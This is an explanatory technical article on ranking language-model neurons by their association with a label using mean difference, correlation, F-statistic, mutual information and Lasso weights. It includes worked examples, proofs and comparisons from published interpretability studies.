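# Ranking neurons by their association with a label: mean difference, correlation, F-statistic, mutual information and Lasso coefficients

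## What it means to rank neurons for a label

Ranking neurons by their association with a label is a method in interpretability, the field that studies what happens inside trained neural networks. A researcher runs a network on inputs labeled yes or no for some property, such as being French text, records how strongly each neuron activates on each input, and scores each neuron by how closely its activations follow the label. Sorting the neurons by score puts the candidates for a "French neuron" at the top. Researchers use these rankings to find where a network holds a piece of information and to choose neurons to study more closely or alter in experiments.

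Five scores are commonly used to rank neurons for a label. The difference of class means compares a neuron's average activation on inputs with the label and inputs without it. Pearson correlation and the F-statistic measure that difference relative to the spread of the neuron's activations. Mutual information measures how much knowing the activation reduces uncertainty about the label. The Lasso coefficient is the neuron's weight in a classifier trained with an L1 penalty, which penalises large weights and drives many of them to exactly zero. These scores can rank the same neurons differently.

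### The activation matrix

All five scores start from data of the same shape. With n labelled examples and d neurons, the activations fill a matrix $X$ of n rows and d columns, in which $X_{ij}$ is the activation of neuron j on example i. The labels fill a vector $y$ with one entry per example. Examples marked yes form the positive class, and their share of all examples is the prevalence, p. An invented case with four examples and three neurons looks like this:

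| Input | French? | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Le chat dort | yes | 2.1 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| Il pleut encore | yes | 1.7 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| The cat sleeps | no | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| It is still raining | no | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

No formula is needed to pick out neuron 1, which is high on the French sentences and close to zero on the English ones, while the values of the other two neurons overlap between the languages. Real networks have far more neurons. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) studied Pythia, a family of openly available language models. The largest model they studied has 524,288 neurons in 32 layers, or 16,384 per layer.

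Four of the scores are univariate, meaning a neuron's score depends only on its own column and the labels. The L1 coefficient comes from a classifier trained on many columns at once, so a neuron's coefficient can change when another neuron is added to or removed from the data.

### What counts as a neuron

A transformer language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes a vector for each token through a stack of layers. Each layer contains an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately. The MLP multiplies its input by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each coordinate of the result, and multiplies by a second matrix. Gurnee and colleagues use "neuron" only for a coordinate immediately after the nonlinear function. Many other researchers use the word more loosely. In their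 survey *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models*, Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi (2022) apply it to any single output dimension of any component, so a layer of the language model BERT has 768 neurons and one of its attention heads has 64.

The arithmetic of ranking is the same under either definition, but the chance of finding a coordinate that matches a concept is different. Suppose a vector $Wa$ comes out of one matrix and goes straight into another, $V$. For any rotation $R$, replacing $W$ by $RW$ and $V$ by $VR^{T}$ changes the coordinates of the vector between them but not what the network computes, since $VR^{T}RWa = VWa$. We therefore have little reason to expect training to line concepts up with those coordinates. A nonlinear function that acts on each coordinate separately prevents this substitution, because rotating before it and rotating after it give different results. Researchers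 call the coordinates that such a function acts on a privileged basis.

Some evidence supports the argument. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) traced how a Llama model makes verbs agree with their subjects. They needed about a hundred times fewer units when they used coordinates after the nonlinearity than when they used the MLP's outputs.

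Many newer models have gated MLPs, in which a neuron's activation is a product, $a_i = \sigma(g_i)\,u_i$, where $g_i$ and $u_i$ are separate projections of the input. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, point out that strongly positive and strongly negative activations of such a neuron respond to different directions in the input, and they count each neuron as two features, one per sign. A researcher who ranks gated neurons has to decide whether to rank a large negative score as high as a large positive one.

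Even in a privileged basis, a neuron can respond to several unrelated things (polysemanticity). At least some neurons must do so if the network represents more concepts than it has neurons (superposition). To address this, researchers train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder (SAE), to re-express an activation vector $x$ as a longer vector in which only a few entries are active at a time. Its encoder computes $f = g(W_{enc}(x - b_{pre}) + b_{enc})$, where $g$ is a nonlinear function, and each entry of $f$ is an SAE latent. Latents can be ranked in the same way as neurons, with latents as the columns of the matrix. For each concept, *SAEBench* (2025), a widely used test suite for SAEs, picks the latents whose average activations differ most between positive and negative examples.

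Learned units are no longer clearly better columns than neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared neurons with transcoders, which are similar to SAEs but approximate a whole MLP layer using sparse units. Neurons predicted labels at least as well in all eight comparisons, though transcoders were better at detecting specific two-word phrases.

### Why researchers rank instead of searching for the best set

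Researchers often want a small group of neurons that together predict the label. A k-sparse probe makes this goal precise. It is a linear classifier with at most k non-zero weights, so its prediction depends on at most k neurons. Choosing these neurons is difficult because a layer with 16,384 neurons has about 730 billion possible sets of three and about 10<sup>19</sup> sets of five.

Finding the best set is NP-hard, which means no known algorithm solves every case in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. *Sparse Regression* (2019) notes this for models restricted to k input variables, whether the target is a number or a class. However, *Best Subset Selection via a Modern Optimization Lens* (2015) argues that modern integer-programming solvers make the exact problem tractable in practice, and Gurnee and colleagues trained some of their probes with an exact method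 of this kind. Even so, they first ranked the neurons in each layer by mean difference and kept only the top 50, and they stopped the solver after 60 seconds.

Ranking replaces the search with d separate calculations and a sort. For any k, the researcher takes the first k neurons and trains a new classifier on them alone. A drawback is that the sets are nested, so the top two neurons always include the top one, even though the best pair may not include the best single neuron. Univariate scores also don't account for overlap, so two neurons that carry the same information can both rank near the top.

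### Precision, recall, F1 and AUC

To find out how good the chosen neurons are, the researcher tests the probe on examples that played no part in the selection or the training. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 test texts are French and that a one-neuron probe produces these counts:

| | Probe predicts French | Probe predicts not French |
|---|---|---|
| French | 80 true positives | 20 false negatives |
| Not French | 40 false positives | 860 true negatives |

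Precision is the share of positive predictions that are correct, 80/120 or 0.67. Recall is the share of positive examples that the probe finds, 80/100 or 0.80. F1 is their harmonic mean:

$$F1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = 0.73$$

Accuracy is 94% here, but a probe that never predicts French would reach 90% with zero recall.

Precision and recall are also informative separately. Gurnee and colleagues read high recall with low precision as a hint that the neuron responds to something broader than the label, or to several unrelated things. High precision with low recall suggests that the neuron responds to something narrower, such as French nouns when the label is French text.

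Unlike these figures, AUC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not depend on the threshold at which the probe switches from no to yes. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen positive example gets a higher value than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting as half. If three positives have the values 5, 3 and 1 and two negatives have 2 and 0, the positive is higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.83. Random guessing gives 0.5. If the distribution of values within each class stays the same, a change in prevalence affects precision and F1 but not AUC.

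### How labelled data are built

Some labels apply to single tokens, such as "is a verb", and each row of the matrix is then one token. Others apply to a stretch of text, so the researcher must reduce each neuron's many activations to one number. For the language of a text, Gurnee and colleagues averaged each neuron's activations over the tokens of a passage. Averaging is convenient but loses detail. A neuron that activates only on French nouns and one that activates only on French verbs can both have a high average on French passages. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) instead uses the activations at the last token, so that the relevant information has already appeared in the context.

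The choice of negative examples matters more than it may seem, because a score measures only the contrast that the data contain. Gurnee and colleagues illustrate the problem with the label "is politician". Three different neurons could all activate strongly on politicians' names:

| Neuron for | Politicians' names | Other people's names | Political text naming no one | Other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
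| politicians | high | low | low | low |
| political content | high | low | high | low |
| people | high | high | low | low |

If the negatives are only the names of other people, the politician neuron and the political-content neuron behave identically on every row, so no score can separate them. If the negatives are random tokens, very few of them name people who are not politicians, so the people neuron scores almost as well as the politician neuron. Separating all three neurons requires a reasonable number of both difficult kinds of negative: names of people who are not politicians, and political tokens that do not name a politician.

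The same team designed several of its datasets to reduce the number of rival explanations. To look for neurons that detect a compound such as "social security", they collected 2,000 passages that end in the compound, 4,000 that end in its first word followed by something else, and 4,000 that end in its second word preceded by something else. A neuron that detects only "security" also responds to the last group, so it scores lower than one that detects the compound. For verb tense, they took negatives only from other verbs. For facts about people, such as gender, they recorded activations on the surname alone, because a first name often reveals the answer. These precautions only work for rival explanations that the researcher has thought of.

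### How the scores entered the study of neural networks

Researchers introduced the main scores for language networks over about six years. Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, trained a recurrent network with 4,096 units to predict the next byte of Amazon reviews, then fitted L1-penalised classifiers to its states. They used the weights to find a single "sentiment unit" that classified film reviews nearly as well as all the units together. Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2018), in *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*, turned classifier weights into a general ranking method for linguistic labels. They sorted neurons by absolute weight and added an L2 penalty to the L1 penalty, because L1 alone tends to keep one neuron from a correlated group and drop the others. Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing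 Individual Neurons in Language Models*, ranked neurons without a classifier, using the absolute difference between class means, and named the method Probeless. Gurnee and colleagues then compared mean difference, the F-statistic, mutual information and L1 weights on more than 100 labels and seven models. The older scores are still in use. *H-Neurons* (2025), for example, uses L1-penalised logistic regression to find neurons associated with hallucination, in which a language model produces false statements.

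### What a high rank can mean

A researcher may take a high rank as a sign that a neuron is associated with the label, that it is useful for predicting the label, or that the network uses it. These are separate claims, and evidence for one may not establish the others.

Association describes how one column of the matrix relates to the labels of a particular dataset. It can be strong even when the neuron doesn't detect the concept in any ordinary sense. Shabalin and Piotrowski searched for neurons that pick out two-word phrases and reached an average AUC of 0.988, but the text that activated each chosen neuron most strongly almost never contained the phrase.

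A neuron's usefulness for prediction depends on which other neurons are available. If two neurons are exact copies, they have the same association with the label, but the second adds nothing to a probe that already has the first. A sparse classifier may leave one of them out, so a neuron's absence from the classifier is not evidence that it is unrelated to the label. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026), a re-examination of the H-Neurons claims, points out that when many activations are correlated, one run of a sparse probe can select neurons that predict well even though the information is also present elsewhere. Prediction also depends on the classifier. Antverg and Belinkov warn that a good classifier can reach high accuracy with a poor ranking, so accuracy alone does not measure the ranking.

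To test whether the network uses a neuron, a researcher has to change the neuron's activation and observe the effect on the output. Ablation replaces the activation with zero or with its mean, and patching replaces it with the value from another input. When Radford and colleagues fixed the sentiment unit at a positive or negative value, the model generated correspondingly positive or negative reviews. Gurnee and colleagues found that removing neurons that tracked people's gender or occupation, one at a time, barely affected the model's answers to questions about those attributes. They suggest that the model may have computed the fact earlier, with the neuron only responding to it, or that other neurons may serve the same function and compensate for the removal. In the second case, the network does use the neuron, but removing that neuron alone doesn't reveal it.

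## Mean difference, correlation and the F-statistic

For a yes/no label, ranking neurons by F-statistic always gives the same order as ranking them by absolute Pearson correlation. Ranking by mean difference can give a different order because it doesn't adjust for how widely each neuron's activations vary.

### Definitions

Take a single neuron. Let $x_i$ be its activation on example i, and let $y_i$ be the label, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. If $m_1$ is the neuron's average activation on the positive examples and $m_0$ its average on the negative ones, the mean difference is

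$$D = m_1 - m_0.$$

Pearson correlation measures how closely two quantities follow a straight-line relationship. With $\bar{x}$ and $\bar{y}$ for the averages over all n examples, the formula is

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})(y_i - \bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})^2 \, \sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}}.$$

The Pearson correlation r runs from −1 to 1. When one of the two quantities takes only two values, as a yes/no label does, statisticians call r the point-biserial correlation. The value is the same under either name. SciPy, a Python library for scientific computing, has a separate function for each, and both return the same result.

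The F-statistic comes from one-way analysis of variance (ANOVA), a method for comparing the averages of several groups. It splits the variation in a neuron's activations into a part between the classes and a part within them:

$$SSB = n_1 (m_1 - \bar{x})^2 + n_0 (m_0 - \bar{x})^2, \qquad SSW = \sum_{\text{positives}} (x_i - m_1)^2 + \sum_{\text{negatives}} (x_i - m_0)^2,$$

where $n_1$ and $n_0$ are the numbers of positive and negative examples. F is the ratio of the two parts after dividing each by its degrees of freedom, which are 1 and n − 2 when there are two classes:

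$$F = \frac{SSB / 1}{SSW / (n - 2)}.$$

For the three neurons in the table of French and English sentences above, the scores are:

| | Mean difference | Correlation | F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | 1.85 | 0.99 | 80.5 |
| Neuron 2 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Neuron 3 | −0.10 | −0.12 | 0.03 |

All three scores rank neuron 1 first. Neurons 2 and 3 have mean differences of the same size, but neuron 3's activations vary four times as much within each language, so its correlation and F-statistic are closer to zero than neuron 2's.

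### Why correlation and F give the same ranking

The proof expresses both scores in terms of the gap D, the prevalence p, its complement q = 1 − p, and the variance within the classes. Let $s_1^2$ and $s_0^2$ be the variances of the activations inside the positive and negative classes. Their weighted average is the within-class variance:

$$W = p s_1^2 + q s_0^2.$$

The neuron's overall average is $\bar{x} = p m_1 + q m_0$. The positive average therefore lies $qD$ above it and the negative average lies $pD$ below it. The variance between the classes is

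$$p(qD)^2 + q(pD)^2 = pqD^2(q + p) = pqD^2,$$

and the total variance is $W + pqD^2$.

To get the correlation, we also need the covariance of the activation and the label. The average of $x_i y_i$ is $p m_1$, because the negative examples contribute zero. Subtracting $\bar{x}\bar{y} = p\bar{x}$ leaves $p(m_1 - \bar{x}) = pqD$. The variance of the label is $pq$. Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations and squaring gives

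$$r^2 = \frac{(pqD)^2}{pq\,(W + pqD^2)} = \frac{pqD^2}{W + pqD^2}.$$

So $r^2$ is the share of the neuron's variance that lies between the classes.

For F, the sums of squares are $SSB = npqD^2$ and $SSW = nW$, which gives $F = (n-2)\,pqD^2 / W$. Since $1 - r^2 = W/(W + pqD^2)$, the ratio $pqD^2/W$ equals $r^2/(1 - r^2)$, and

$$F = (n - 2)\,\frac{r^2}{1 - r^2}.$$

Every neuron in the dataset has the same n, and $r^2/(1 - r^2)$ increases whenever $r^2$ does. Sorting by F therefore gives the same ranking as sorting by $|r|$.

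Statistical software uses the same identity. The documentation for *sklearn.feature_selection.f_regression*, in the Python library scikit-learn, describes a function that computes the correlation and then converts it to F. *Point Biserial and Biserial Correlations*, from the manual of the statistics package NCSS, gives the conversion to the t-statistic of a two-sample t-test, $t = r\sqrt{n-2}/\sqrt{1-r^2}$, whose square is F. The ratio $pqD^2/W$ is also called Fisher's criterion. *An Introduction to Variable and Feature Selection* (Guyon and Elisseeff, 2003) describes it as closely related to the squared correlation when there are two classes.

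F grows with the size of the dataset, so a neuron with the same correlation gets an F about ten times larger on 10,000 examples than on 1,000. This makes F awkward for comparing neurons across datasets of different sizes. Correlation does not grow with dataset size, although it does depend on the label's prevalence.

### When mean difference gives a different ranking

Suppose a dataset has 1,000 examples, half of them positive. Neuron A has a larger gap between the classes than neuron B, but its activations are much more spread out:

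| | Gap D | Within-class standard deviation | Between-class variance $pqD^2$ | Within-class variance W | r | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron A | 2 | 4 | 1 | 16 | 0.24 | 62 |
| Neuron B | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.71 | 998 |

Mean difference ranks neuron A first, but correlation and the F-statistic rank neuron B first because half of B's variance lies between the classes, compared with one seventeenth of A's.

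B is clearly the better predictor of the label. If the activations in each class follow a normal distribution, a threshold halfway between the class averages classifies 84% of examples correctly with B and 60% with A. The AUC is 0.92 for B and 0.64 for A.

Dividing by spread can also help when selecting a group of neurons. Guyon and Elisseeff note that ranking by Fisher's criterion is optimal for Fisher's linear discriminant, a standard classifier, when the variables are uncorrelated within the classes. The squared separation of a group of neurons is then the sum of their individual $D^2/W$ values, so the k neurons with the highest values form the best group of k. Neurons in a real layer are often correlated, in which case this is no longer guaranteed.

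Dividing by spread also has a drawback, because it can rank a neuron highly even if its activation barely changes. A neuron with a gap of 0.001 and a standard deviation of 0.0005 has the same correlation as neuron B. Unless its outgoing weights are very large, such small changes in activation have little effect on the rest of the network. A researcher who plans to alter the chosen neurons may therefore prefer mean difference, which favours neurons with larger changes in activation, although it ignores their outgoing weights.

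Mean difference is only slightly faster than F, so speed is little reason to choose it. In the comparison by Gurnee and colleagues, runs averaged 0.292 seconds with mean difference, 0.303 seconds with F and 0.257 seconds with neurons chosen at random. Computing F requires only one extra quantity per class, the sum of squared activations.

The same comparison probably understates how much the two rankings can differ. Before applying the other methods, the team kept only the 1,024 neurons in each layer with the largest mean difference. That is half of a layer in their smallest model and one sixteenth in their largest. A neuron like B, with a small mean difference and a very small spread, could have dropped out before the team computed its F. This may partly explain why the neurons chosen by F and by mean difference predicted labels almost equally well.

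### Standardising the neurons

A common remedy for differences in scale is to standardise each neuron by subtracting its overall average and dividing by its overall standard deviation. Guyon and Elisseeff advise considering normalisation when variables are not measured on comparable scales. They give the example of gene-expression data, where the amount of product can differ by several orders of magnitude between genes.

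Standardising removes the disagreement between the scores entirely. The total standard deviation is $\sqrt{W + pqD^2}$, so the standardised gap is

$$\frac{D}{\sqrt{W + pqD^2}} = \frac{r}{\sqrt{pq}}.$$

The factor $\sqrt{pq}$ is the same for every neuron, so ranking by standardised mean difference gives the same order as ranking by correlation. In the example, standardising reduces A's gap from 2 to 0.49 and increases B's from 1 to 1.41. Multiplying both by $\sqrt{pq} = 0.5$ gives the correlations of 0.24 and 0.71. Standardising does not change correlation or F, because multiplying a neuron's activations by a positive constant, or adding a constant to them, affects neither.

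The result is exact only if the averages and standard deviations come from the labelled dataset. If they come from a larger general corpus, the ranking falls somewhere between the two, because a neuron's spread in the corpus may differ from its spread in the labelled data.

Differences in scale between neurons can be arbitrary. In a gated MLP, where a neuron's activation is $\sigma(g_i)\,u_i$, doubling the weights that produce $u_i$ and halving the neuron's outgoing weights leaves the network's output unchanged but doubles the neuron's activations and therefore its mean difference. Two networks that compute the same function can therefore have different mean-difference rankings but identical correlation rankings. Scale also matters when a researcher ranks neurons from several layers in one list, because a layer with larger activations overall can fill the top places.

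Other ways of correcting for scale rank neurons differently from correlation. *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models* (Fan, Dalvi and colleagues, 2023) proposes a score called MeanSelect, which divides the mean difference by the range of the neuron's activations on the positive examples. That range depends on just two examples, the highest and the lowest. Suppose a neuron's activations on 500 positive examples range from 0 to 4 and its mean difference is 2, for a score of 0.5. If one of those activations changes from 2 to 40, the mean difference rises slightly to 2.08 and the score falls to 0.05. Extreme activations on negative examples have no effect on the divisor.

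### Unusually large activations

Some neurons have high activations on every input. Fan and colleagues point out that such a neuron can look important if a researcher considers only its activations on the concept, and that subtracting its average activation on other inputs corrects for this. All three scores include this subtraction, so adding 50 to all of a neuron's activations changes none of them.

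A neuron whose activations are large and also vary widely is a problem for mean difference. Suppose a neuron is unrelated to the label and has a standard deviation of 100. With 500 examples in each class, chance alone typically produces a gap of about

$$\sqrt{\frac{100^2}{500} + \frac{100^2}{500}} = 6.3,$$

which is larger than the gaps of both A and B. The corresponding correlation is only about 0.03. A few neurons of this kind can take the top places in a ranking by mean difference without carrying any information about the label.

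A single extreme value can have a similar effect. Suppose a neuron's activation is 1,000 on one positive example and zero on every other example. Its average over the 500 positives is 2, so its mean difference equals neuron A's. But its correlation is 0.03 and its F is exactly 1, which is close to the average F for a neuron unrelated to the label.

Correlation and F have the opposite weakness, because one extreme value can hide a good neuron. Take neuron B, with an average of 1 on positives and 0 on negatives, and change its activation on one negative example from 0 to 50:

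| Neuron B | Mean difference | r | F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.0 | 0.71 | 998 |
| One activation changed to 50 | 0.9 | 0.26 | 74 |

One example in a thousand is enough to cut F by more than 90%, because the variance depends on squared deviations. B's AUC, which depends only on the order of the activations, would fall by 0.002. It is therefore worth plotting a neuron's activations for each class when the scores rank it very differently. A researcher can also replace the activations with their ranks before computing the correlation, or cap extreme values, but both discard information about how strongly the neuron activates.

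### Signed and absolute scores

The mean difference D is positive if the neuron's activation is higher, on average, when the label is present, and negative if it is lower. Sorting signed scores from highest to lowest puts neurons that are more active with the label at the top and neurons that are less active with it at the bottom. Sorting by absolute score puts both kinds at the top. F is never negative, so it can't distinguish the two kinds, but the researcher can get the direction from the sign of D.

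A linear classifier can use positively and negatively associated neurons equally well, since it can give a neuron a negative weight, so absolute scores suit prediction. Signed scores are better for finding neurons that detect a concept, because a high absolute score can also come from a neuron that detects something else. In a dataset of French and English texts, for example, an "English neuron" can have the same absolute score for the label "is French" as a French neuron. The problem shrinks when the negatives are more varied. If English makes up one eighth of the negatives, a neuron with an average activation of 3 on English and 0 on everything else has a mean difference of −0.375.

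Guyon and Elisseeff mention the compromise of sorting variables by signed correlation and taking a chosen number from each end of the list.

The sign of the difference does not always show whether a neuron is active. These three neurons all have an absolute mean difference of 3:

| Average on positives | Average on negatives | D | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 3 | Activates for the label |
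| 0 | 3 | −3 | Activates when the label is absent |
| −3 | 0 | −3 | Takes strongly negative values for the label |

In the Pythia models that Gurnee and colleagues studied, a large negative mean difference must come from high activations on the negative examples, because the models' activation function, GELU, never outputs less than about −0.17. In a gated MLP, activations can be strongly negative, so a signed ranking would put a neuron that responds only to the label, but with strongly negative activations, at the bottom. Looking at the two class averages separately distinguishes these cases.

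Published descriptions of mean difference differ on whether the score is signed. Gurnee and colleagues describe it in their main text as an absolute difference between class means, but the formula in their appendix is signed. Antverg and Belinkov define Probeless with absolute values. Fan and colleagues attribute Probeless to them but write it as a signed difference, while ranking the weights of their Lasso classifier by absolute value. If their code follows these formulas, a neuron whose activation falls sharply when a concept is present could rank first under Lasso and last under Probeless. Part of any disagreement between the two methods would then come from how they treat sign. Reproducing these rankings therefore requires checking the code as well as the formulas.

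### Labels with more than two classes

Some properties, such as the language of a text or the part of speech of a word, have several values. One option is to turn each value into its own yes/no label, such as "French or not", as Gurnee and colleagues do for all their categorical properties. The alternative is to give each neuron one score for the whole property.

For mean difference, Antverg and Belinkov add up the absolute gaps between the averages of every pair of classes:

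$$\sum_{z, z'} |m_z - m_{z'}|,$$

where $m_z$ is the neuron's average activation on class z. With two classes this reduces to the ordinary absolute difference, apart from a constant factor that does not affect the ranking.

For F with K classes, the between-class part becomes $SSB = \sum_z n_z (m_z - \bar{x})^2$, where $n_z$ is the number of examples in class z. The within-class part adds up the squared deviations from each class's own average, and the formula is

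$$F = \frac{SSB/(K-1)}{SSW/(n-K)}.$$

Correlation requires a number for each class, and this is where it stops agreeing with F. Suppose a dataset has 333 texts in each of three languages, and a researcher codes French as 1, English as 2 and German as 3. Two neurons both have a standard deviation of 1 within each language:

| Average on French, English, German | Summed gaps (each pair once) | r | F |
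|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 2, 0 | 4 | 0 | 443 |
| 0, 1, 2 | 4 | 0.63 | 332 |

The first neuron separates English from the other classes very clearly, but its correlation with the code is zero because its average activation rises from code 1 to code 2 and falls from code 2 to code 3. Swapping the codes for English and German changes the correlation to 0.59. F is 443 under either coding because it does not depend on the order of the classes.

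Correlation is therefore a poor choice for unordered classes. It is better suited to labels whose numbers are meaningful, such as star ratings from 1 to 5. Even then, ANOVA's F can detect differences between classes that do not follow a straight line, while the F from scikit-learn's f_regression cannot, because it is computed from the correlation. The two versions of F are identical for a yes/no label, so the choice between them matters only for numerical labels or more than two classes.

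With three classes, the summed gaps always equal twice the distance between the highest and lowest averages, so the position of the middle class has no effect. This is why both neurons in the table score 4. The sum also gives every class equal weight, so an unreliable average from a class with very few examples can raise a neuron's score. F gives larger classes more weight.

Both multi-class scores tend to favour neurons that divide the classes evenly. Suppose there are nine languages with equal numbers of texts, and each neuron's average on each language is either 0 or 1. If a neuron separates one language from the other eight, 8 pairs of languages have a gap of 1. If it separates four languages from five, 20 pairs do, so its summed gap is 2.5 times as large, and so is its F if the within-class variance is the same. A high multi-class score is therefore a sign that a neuron varies with language,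 but the neuron may not single out any one language, so a researcher looking for a French neuron needs the yes/no label.

### F as a statistical test

Statisticians designed F to test whether a set of groups have the same underlying average. The test produces a p-value, the probability of an F at least as large as the observed one if the averages really are equal. SciPy lists three assumptions that have to hold for the p-value to be valid:

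- The examples are independent of each other.
- The values in each group come from a normal distribution.
- The groups have the same underlying standard deviation.

Neuron activations can easily violate all the assumptions of the F-test. Tokens from the same passage are not independent, and the part-of-speech dataset that Gurnee and colleagues used has 281,044 tokens from only 1,438 sequences. Activations after GELU are far from normal, with an enormous spike around zero, so the same team often plotted the values from before GELU. The standard deviations are also likely to differ if a neuron detects the label well, since its activation would stay near zero on negative examples and vary on positive ones. SciPy's documentation lists alternatives that may still be usable, including the Kruskal-Wallis test, which uses ranks instead of values.

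Ranking neurons by F requires much weaker assumptions. F is a ratio of two measured quantities, and it puts neurons in the same order as $|r|$ whatever the distribution of the activations. Guyon and Elisseeff note that a researcher can use the correlation formula without treating the data as random draws. The ranking then correctly describes the dataset. But expecting the same neurons to rank highest in new data requires the examples to be representative and numerous enough.

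Even a valid p-value is a poor measure of how strong an association is. With 1,000 examples, any F above about 3.85 is significant at the 5% level, and an F of 3.85 corresponds to a correlation of only 0.06. Neurons A and B both pass this threshold easily, despite the large difference in how well they predict the label. Sorting by F also avoids ties that sorting by p-value can produce. With 10,000 examples, a neuron with B's correlation has a p-value so small that standard computer arithmetic rounds it to zero, so all such neurons would tie for first place.

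## Mutual information and relationships that class means miss

Mean difference, correlation and the F-statistic are zero when a neuron's average activation is the same in both classes, even if its activations differ between the classes in other ways. Mutual information is zero only when the activations have the same distribution in both classes, so it can detect any kind of relationship with the label, including some that a linear classifier cannot use.

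### Definition

Before we see a neuron's activation, our uncertainty about a yes/no label is its entropy,

$$H(Y) = -p\log_2 p - q\log_2 q,$$

where p is the prevalence and q = 1 − p. This is 1 bit when half the examples are positive. Seeing the activation x changes the probability of "yes" from p to $P(\text{yes} \mid x)$, and the entropy changes accordingly. Mutual information is the average reduction in entropy:

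$$I = H(Y) - H(Y \mid X).$$

Suppose 500 of 1,000 texts are French, and a neuron is active on 400 of the French texts and 100 of the others. A text then has an 80% chance of being French if the neuron is active and a 20% chance if it is inactive. Knowing whether the neuron is active reduces the entropy of the label from 1 bit to 0.72 bits in both cases, so the mutual information is 0.28 bits. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and 1 bit is 0.693 nats.

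Most activations are continuous, so the general formula uses the density of activations in each class, $f_1$ for positives and $f_0$ for negatives, and the overall density $f = p f_1 + q f_0$:

$$I = p\int f_1(x)\log\frac{f_1(x)}{f(x)}\,dx + q\int f_0(x)\log\frac{f_0(x)}{f(x)}\,dx.$$

The formula compares the whole shape of the two distributions. It extends to labels with more than two classes by adding a term for each class, and the classes don't need to be coded as numbers. Rescaling a neuron's activations, or applying any other one-to-one transformation to them, doesn't change the result. Mutual information can't exceed the entropy of the label, so its maximum is lower for rare labels.

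Guyon and Elisseeff note that mutual information sets a lower bound on the error rate of any classifier. For a yes/no label, the error rate e must satisfy $-e\log_2 e - (1-e)\log_2(1-e) \ge H(Y \mid X)$. In the French example, any classifier that reads only this neuron must be wrong at least 20% of the time.

### A neuron with equal class means

Consider a neuron whose activation is close to −2 on half of the positive examples, close to +2 on the other half, and close to 0 on the negatives. Half of the examples are positive, and the activations in each of the three clusters have a standard deviation of 0.3. The table compares this two-sided neuron with neuron B from the previous section, which has a class gap of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5:

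| | Two-sided neuron | Neuron B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 0 | 1 |
| Correlation | 0 | 0.71 |
| F (1,000 examples) | 0 | 998 |
| AUC | 0.5 | 0.92 |
| Mutual information | over 0.99 bits | 0.49 bits |
| Best accuracy with one threshold | 75% | 84% |

The two-sided neuron's activation almost completely determines the label, but only mutual information shows this. AUC misses the relationship because it measures whether positives tend to have higher activations than negatives. Positives near +2 are above nearly every negative and those near −2 are below nearly every negative, so the two groups cancel out.

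The last row shows the drawback of ranking by mutual information, which puts the two-sided neuron first even though neuron B makes a better linear probe. A linear probe on a single neuron predicts "yes" on one side of a threshold and "no" on the other. For the two-sided neuron, a threshold at +1 classifies all the negatives and half of the positives correctly, for an accuracy of 75%, and no other threshold does noticeably better. Logistic regression would usually do worse, with accuracy close to 50%, because equal class averages make its best-fitting weight zero.

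The neuron's high mutual information score is a drawback if the aim is to build a linear probe, but it is correct if the aim is to find where the network holds information about the label. The next layer multiplies the neuron's activation by fixed weights, so the two kinds of positive example push that layer's inputs in opposite directions. The nonlinear functions in later layers can still recombine them.

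Guyon and Elisseeff suggest transforming a variable, for example by squaring it, before computing the correlation. Squaring the two-sided neuron's activations raises their correlation with the label from 0 to 0.92. Splitting the activations into their positive part, $\max(x, 0)$, and their negative part, $\max(-x, 0)$, gives two columns that each have a correlation of 0.51. Splitting also shows whether the two sides respond to different things, such as French nouns and French verbs.

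### Where class means fail

An ordinary MLP neuron can't have this two-sided shape, because ReLU replaces negative values with zero and GELU's output barely goes below zero. Gated MLP neurons can have it, and so can the hidden-state dimensions that some studies call neurons, since both can take large values of either sign.

Even if a neuron's activation is never negative, its class means can still be equal when it responds to several unrelated things. Suppose its activation is about 2 on French text, 4 on computer code and 0 on English. If the non-French examples are half code and half English, their average is also 2, so the mean difference for "is French" is zero and the AUC is 0.5. But this exact match depends on the mix of non-French examples. If code makes up only a tenth of them, the correlation is 0.69. A neuron that responds to several things is therefore more likely to have a reduced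 score than a score of zero.

Correlation can also be misleading when higher activations consistently go with the label. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that some MLP neurons apply a threshold, for example by activating only when both "Eiffel" and "Tower" are present. Others may saturate, meaning that they collect many small pieces of evidence for something like "is Python code" but level off once there is enough. In the next table, every neuron has an activation of 0 on negatives and half of the examples are positive:

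| Activation on positives | Correlation | AUC | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half at 1, half at 19 | 0.62 | 1 | 1 bit |
| Same neuron, saturating at 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 bit |
| Same neuron, with 10 subtracted and negative results set to 0 | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.31 bits |

The first neuron separates the classes perfectly, but its correlation is lower than neuron B's because its activations vary so much among the positives. Saturation removes that variation without losing any information about the label. Thresholding makes half of the positives indistinguishable from negatives, but the correlation hardly changes. AUC works as well as mutual information in all three cases and is easier to compute. Mutual information has a clear advantage only when the relationship changes direction, so a neuron with high mutual information and an AUC near 0.5 is worth plotting.

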